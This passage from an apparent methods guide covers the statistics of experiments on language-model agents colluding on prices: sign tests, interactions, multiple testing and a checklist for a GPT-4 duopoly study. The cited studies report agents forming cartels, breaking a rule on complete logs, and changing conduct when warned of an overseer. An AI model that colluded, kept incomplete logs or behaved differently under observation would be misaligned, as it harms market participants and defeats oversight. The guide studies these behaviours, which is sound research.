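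Ties can reduce even 15 histories to an effective sample of this size. When an audit message told agents that they had broken the rule about complete logs, DeepSeek's collusion fell in six histories and stayed the same in nine, so p = 0.031. Gemini's fell in three and stayed the same in twelve, so p = 0.25, even though it rose in none. Both models colluded in every episode of the control arm, where the reward continued without a penalty or an audit message. A history in which the agents still colluded in every episode after the message therefore counts as a tie, and the many ties leave few histories for the test to use. Cahyono is right to call the results of his database task "counts, not tests", since it had only five histories.

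A paired t-test also uses the size of each change, and its p-value can fall below 0.05 with five pairs. But it relies on the changes being roughly normally distributed, and five pairs are too few to check that.

### Varying dialogue and the prompt together

A two-by-two experiment tests two components in every combination. The average prices in this example are invented.

| Prompt | No dialogue | Dialogue | Effect of dialogue |
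|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.0 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Encouraging | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.6 |

Dialogue raises the price by 0.8 with the default prompt and by 0.6 with the encouraging one. The difference between these effects, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, is the interaction. It seems to show that dialogue has less effect on firms already told to cooperate.

But the ceiling at the cartel price of 8 could explain the interaction on its own. If the two effects were additive, encouraged firms with dialogue would charge 7.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 8.2, which is above the ceiling.

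The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effect of dialogue is measured in price or profit. If both firms charge the average prices in the table, dialogue raises the profit index by 0.24 with the default prompt and by 0.09 with the encouraging one. The encouraging prompt therefore reduces the effect of dialogue on profit by more than 60%, but reduces its effect on price by a quarter.

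Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. With a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an interaction of 0.2 would take about 71 runs in each of the four arms.

Agrawal and colleagues' experiment crossed a warning about an overseer with pressure from a chief executive in a two-by-two design, and the interaction was large. The warning lowered the trade price by $4.28 without the pressure but by only $0.10 with it. The interaction is therefore $4.18, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of $1.50 to $6.90. Averaging the two effects gives a reduction of about $2.20, which doesn't describe either situation well.

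### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

If collusion requires both dialogue and background knowledge, it can't be divided into shares, such as 60% from dialogue and 40% from knowledge. Suppose firms need to know why a cartel is profitable and also need a way to agree on a price. If the experimenter replaced the model with an equally capable one that knew nothing about cartels, collusion would stop even though the agents could still talk.

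| Background knowledge | No dialogue | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 6 | 6 |
| Present | 6 | 8 |

Removing either dialogue or background knowledge lowers the price from 8 to the competitive price of 6, which eliminates 100% of the increase. The two shares add up to 200%, but both are correct because each measures the effect of removing one component while the other remains. If either component were enough on its own to raise the price to 8, removing just one would change nothing, and both shares would be 0%.

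One rule for dividing the increase, the Shapley value from game theory, would give each component half. But this is only a convention for assigning credit, and a regulator who closed the channel in this example would remove the whole increase. An experimenter should therefore report the price for every combination of components rather than each component's share of the increase.

### What to decide before the first run

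An experimenter who tries several measures, time windows or definitions of collusion and reports the most striking result is more likely to raise a false alarm. Before starting, the experimenter should write down one main measure, one main comparison and the number of runs, and should not keep adding runs until the difference becomes significant.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If nothing has any effect, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With six tests, this raises the 15.7 in the sample-size formula to about 24.

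Cahyono reports many sign tests and describes no correction for multiple testing, though some of his results would survive one. Deleting the reasons given with verdicts lowered GPT-6-Luna's collusion (p = 0.0018), and that result would hold after correcting for 27 tests. The effect of the audit message on DeepSeek (p = 0.031) would not survive a correction for even two. He labels his additional experiments exploratory, which is a sensible alternative to correcting for every test.

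When several comparisons use the same arm, an error in that arm affects all of them. Agrawal and colleagues used one set of ten sessions both as the arm with messages and as the baseline for the experiments on pressure and oversight. If prices in those sessions happened to be $1 too high, the effect of messages would look $1 too large and the effect of pressure $1 too small.

A claim that a component has no effect needs its own test, because a non-significant result may mean there were too few runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which specify in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. If a pricing experiment set the bounds at ±0.2, an interval from −0.10 to 0.15 would support a claim of no effect, while an interval from −0.4 to 0.6 would be inconclusive. The same paper uses a null test, which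 compares two samples of the same unchanged model. If the analysis regularly finds a difference between them, the analysis is faulty.

The experimenter should report every run, including those that failed or looked odd. Suppose two arms have the same expected price, and each has five runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. A researcher who shows only the highest-priced run from one arm and the lowest-priced from the other will, on average, show a gap of 0.7. Fish and colleagues avoid this by plotting a point for every run.

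### Reading the arms together

A combination of arms can rule out several explanations for collusion, but no single arm identifies the cause. The conclusions in this table apply to the model and market tested. "As high" and "no change" mean the difference is within equivalence bounds.

| Pattern across the arms | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Live dialogue raises prices, but undelivered messages and messages from another run don't | Exchanging messages with a partner who can respond raises prices |
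| Undelivered messages raise prices as much as live dialogue | Having a channel or writing more is enough, without anything from the partner |
| Dialogue raises prices, which fall to the silent level after it stops | The extra price depends on continued dialogue |
| Prices stay up after dialogue stops, and fall when old notes are deleted but not after a sham edit | Dialogue raised the price, and the notes help to sustain it |
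| Prices are as high without dialogue, and fall when agents can't see rivals' past prices | Dialogue is unnecessary, and the price history helps to keep prices high |
| Prices are as high without dialogue, and differ between neutral-looking prompts | Dialogue is unnecessary, and the instructions affect the price |
| The collusion index falls as the experimenter raises both benchmark prices | Agents may rely on a fixed figure, from memory or from the prompt |
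| The index shows no change when the benchmarks move | Agents respond to the market, possibly with the help of general economic knowledge |
| Removing either of two components restores the competitive price | Both components are necessary |
| The arms don't differ significantly, but the interval is wide | None |

Several patterns can occur together. For example, the price history might keep prices at 7 even without dialogue, and dialogue might then raise them to 8. The conclusion would include both findings.

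### A checklist for published claims

These questions cover the main weaknesses of such experiments. The answers are for the GPT-4 duopoly of Wu and colleagues.

| Question | The GPT-4 duopoly |
|---|---|
| How many independent runs does each arm have? | Five |
| Does the study report every run, with an average and a measure of spread? | No; it shows at most two price curves per arm |
| Do the arms differ in only one component? | No; the channel also brings extra wording and more writing |
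| Are the measure and the run length independent of the outcome? | No; a run ends after 200 rounds of collusion |
| Do agents compete when the suspected cause is absent? | No; silent firms settle near 7 |
| Is there room for the effect to appear? | Yes for dialogue, but hardly any for the effect of encouragement on the final price |
| Did the experiment vary every cause that the conclusion names or rules out? | It varied dialogue, but not background knowledge |

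The claim that opening a channel raised prices is the best supported. Wu and colleagues report consistent results across all five runs. If every talking run ended at a higher price than every silent run, that would be strong evidence even with so few runs. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two separate the high prices completely from the low ones, which gives p = 0.008. Publishing the ten final prices would let readers check this. It would also clear up an ambiguity, because the appendix describes both plotted talking runs as reaching "tacit collusion", while the main text says that talking firms formed a cartel.

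The evidence from stopping the dialogue at round 400 is weaker, because the paper shows only one price curve. Even if all five pairs had charged less after the stop than with continued dialogue, a sign test would give p = 0.0625. Using more saved histories or publishing the size of each change would fix this.

More runs would not strengthen the claim that background knowledge played no part, because 50 slow price rises would be as compatible with that knowledge as five.
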